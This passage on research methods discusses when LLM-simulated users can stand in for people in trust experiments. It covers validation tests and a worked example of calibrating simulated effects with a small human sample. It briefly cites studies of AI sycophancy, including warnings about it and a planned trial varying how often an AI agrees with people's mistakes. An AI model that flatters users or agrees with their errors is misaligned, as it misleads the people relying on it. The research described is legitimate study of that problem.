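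Trust studies use simulated users to estimate an effect, so the simulated users must do more than match people's average ratings. Li and Ji (2026) make this point in their title, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. For each cue, such as flattery or hedging, researchers would have to compare the simulated and human effects in raw units. A useful simulation's error should be only slightly larger than a repeat human study's, and smaller than that of a simple rule such as "this cue has no effect".

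The comparison between simulated users and people should include cues that have no effect on people, because a simulation that shows an effect for every cue would pass a test that contained only real effects. It should also include combinations of cues, to check whether a simulated effect shrinks or reverses when other cues are present. It must measure ratings and behaviour separately. Warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust but barely changed how they judged their own conduct, so a simulation in which both fell would mislead designers.

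A simulated user can only test calibrated reliance if it makes the same mistakes as people, even on questions that are hard for people but easy for the model. If it rejects wrong answers because it can solve the problem, almost any design will look safe.

Researchers should choose the model, the prompt and the participant descriptions before they see the human results, report results from several models, and ask the simulated users about traits that the treatment can't change. The human results should be absent from the model's training data. Caprini and colleagues' planned trial, which varies how often an AI agrees with people's mistakes, would be a good test if someone ran the simulation before the results came out.

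Simulations can be useful before they pass all of these tests. Researchers can use them to find confusing instructions or to choose which of many combinations to try on people, provided that the conclusions then rest on the people. Hullman and colleagues also describe statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

calibrated effect = simulated effect in the large sample + (human effect − simulated effect in the small sample)

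Suppose praise adds 9 points of trust among 20,000 simulated users and 4 points in an experiment with 400 people. For those same 400 people, the model predicts 8 points. The calibrated effect is 9 + (4 − 8) = 5 points. If the 400 people are a random sample of the population under study, the correction removes the simulation's bias on average, however large that bias is. The method adds more precision the better the model predicts each person's answers, but this was the weakest point of the simulated conjoint experiments. The correction applies only to the kinds of AI responses that the 400 people saw, so a study of competing cues would still have to show people the combinations it draws conclusions about.
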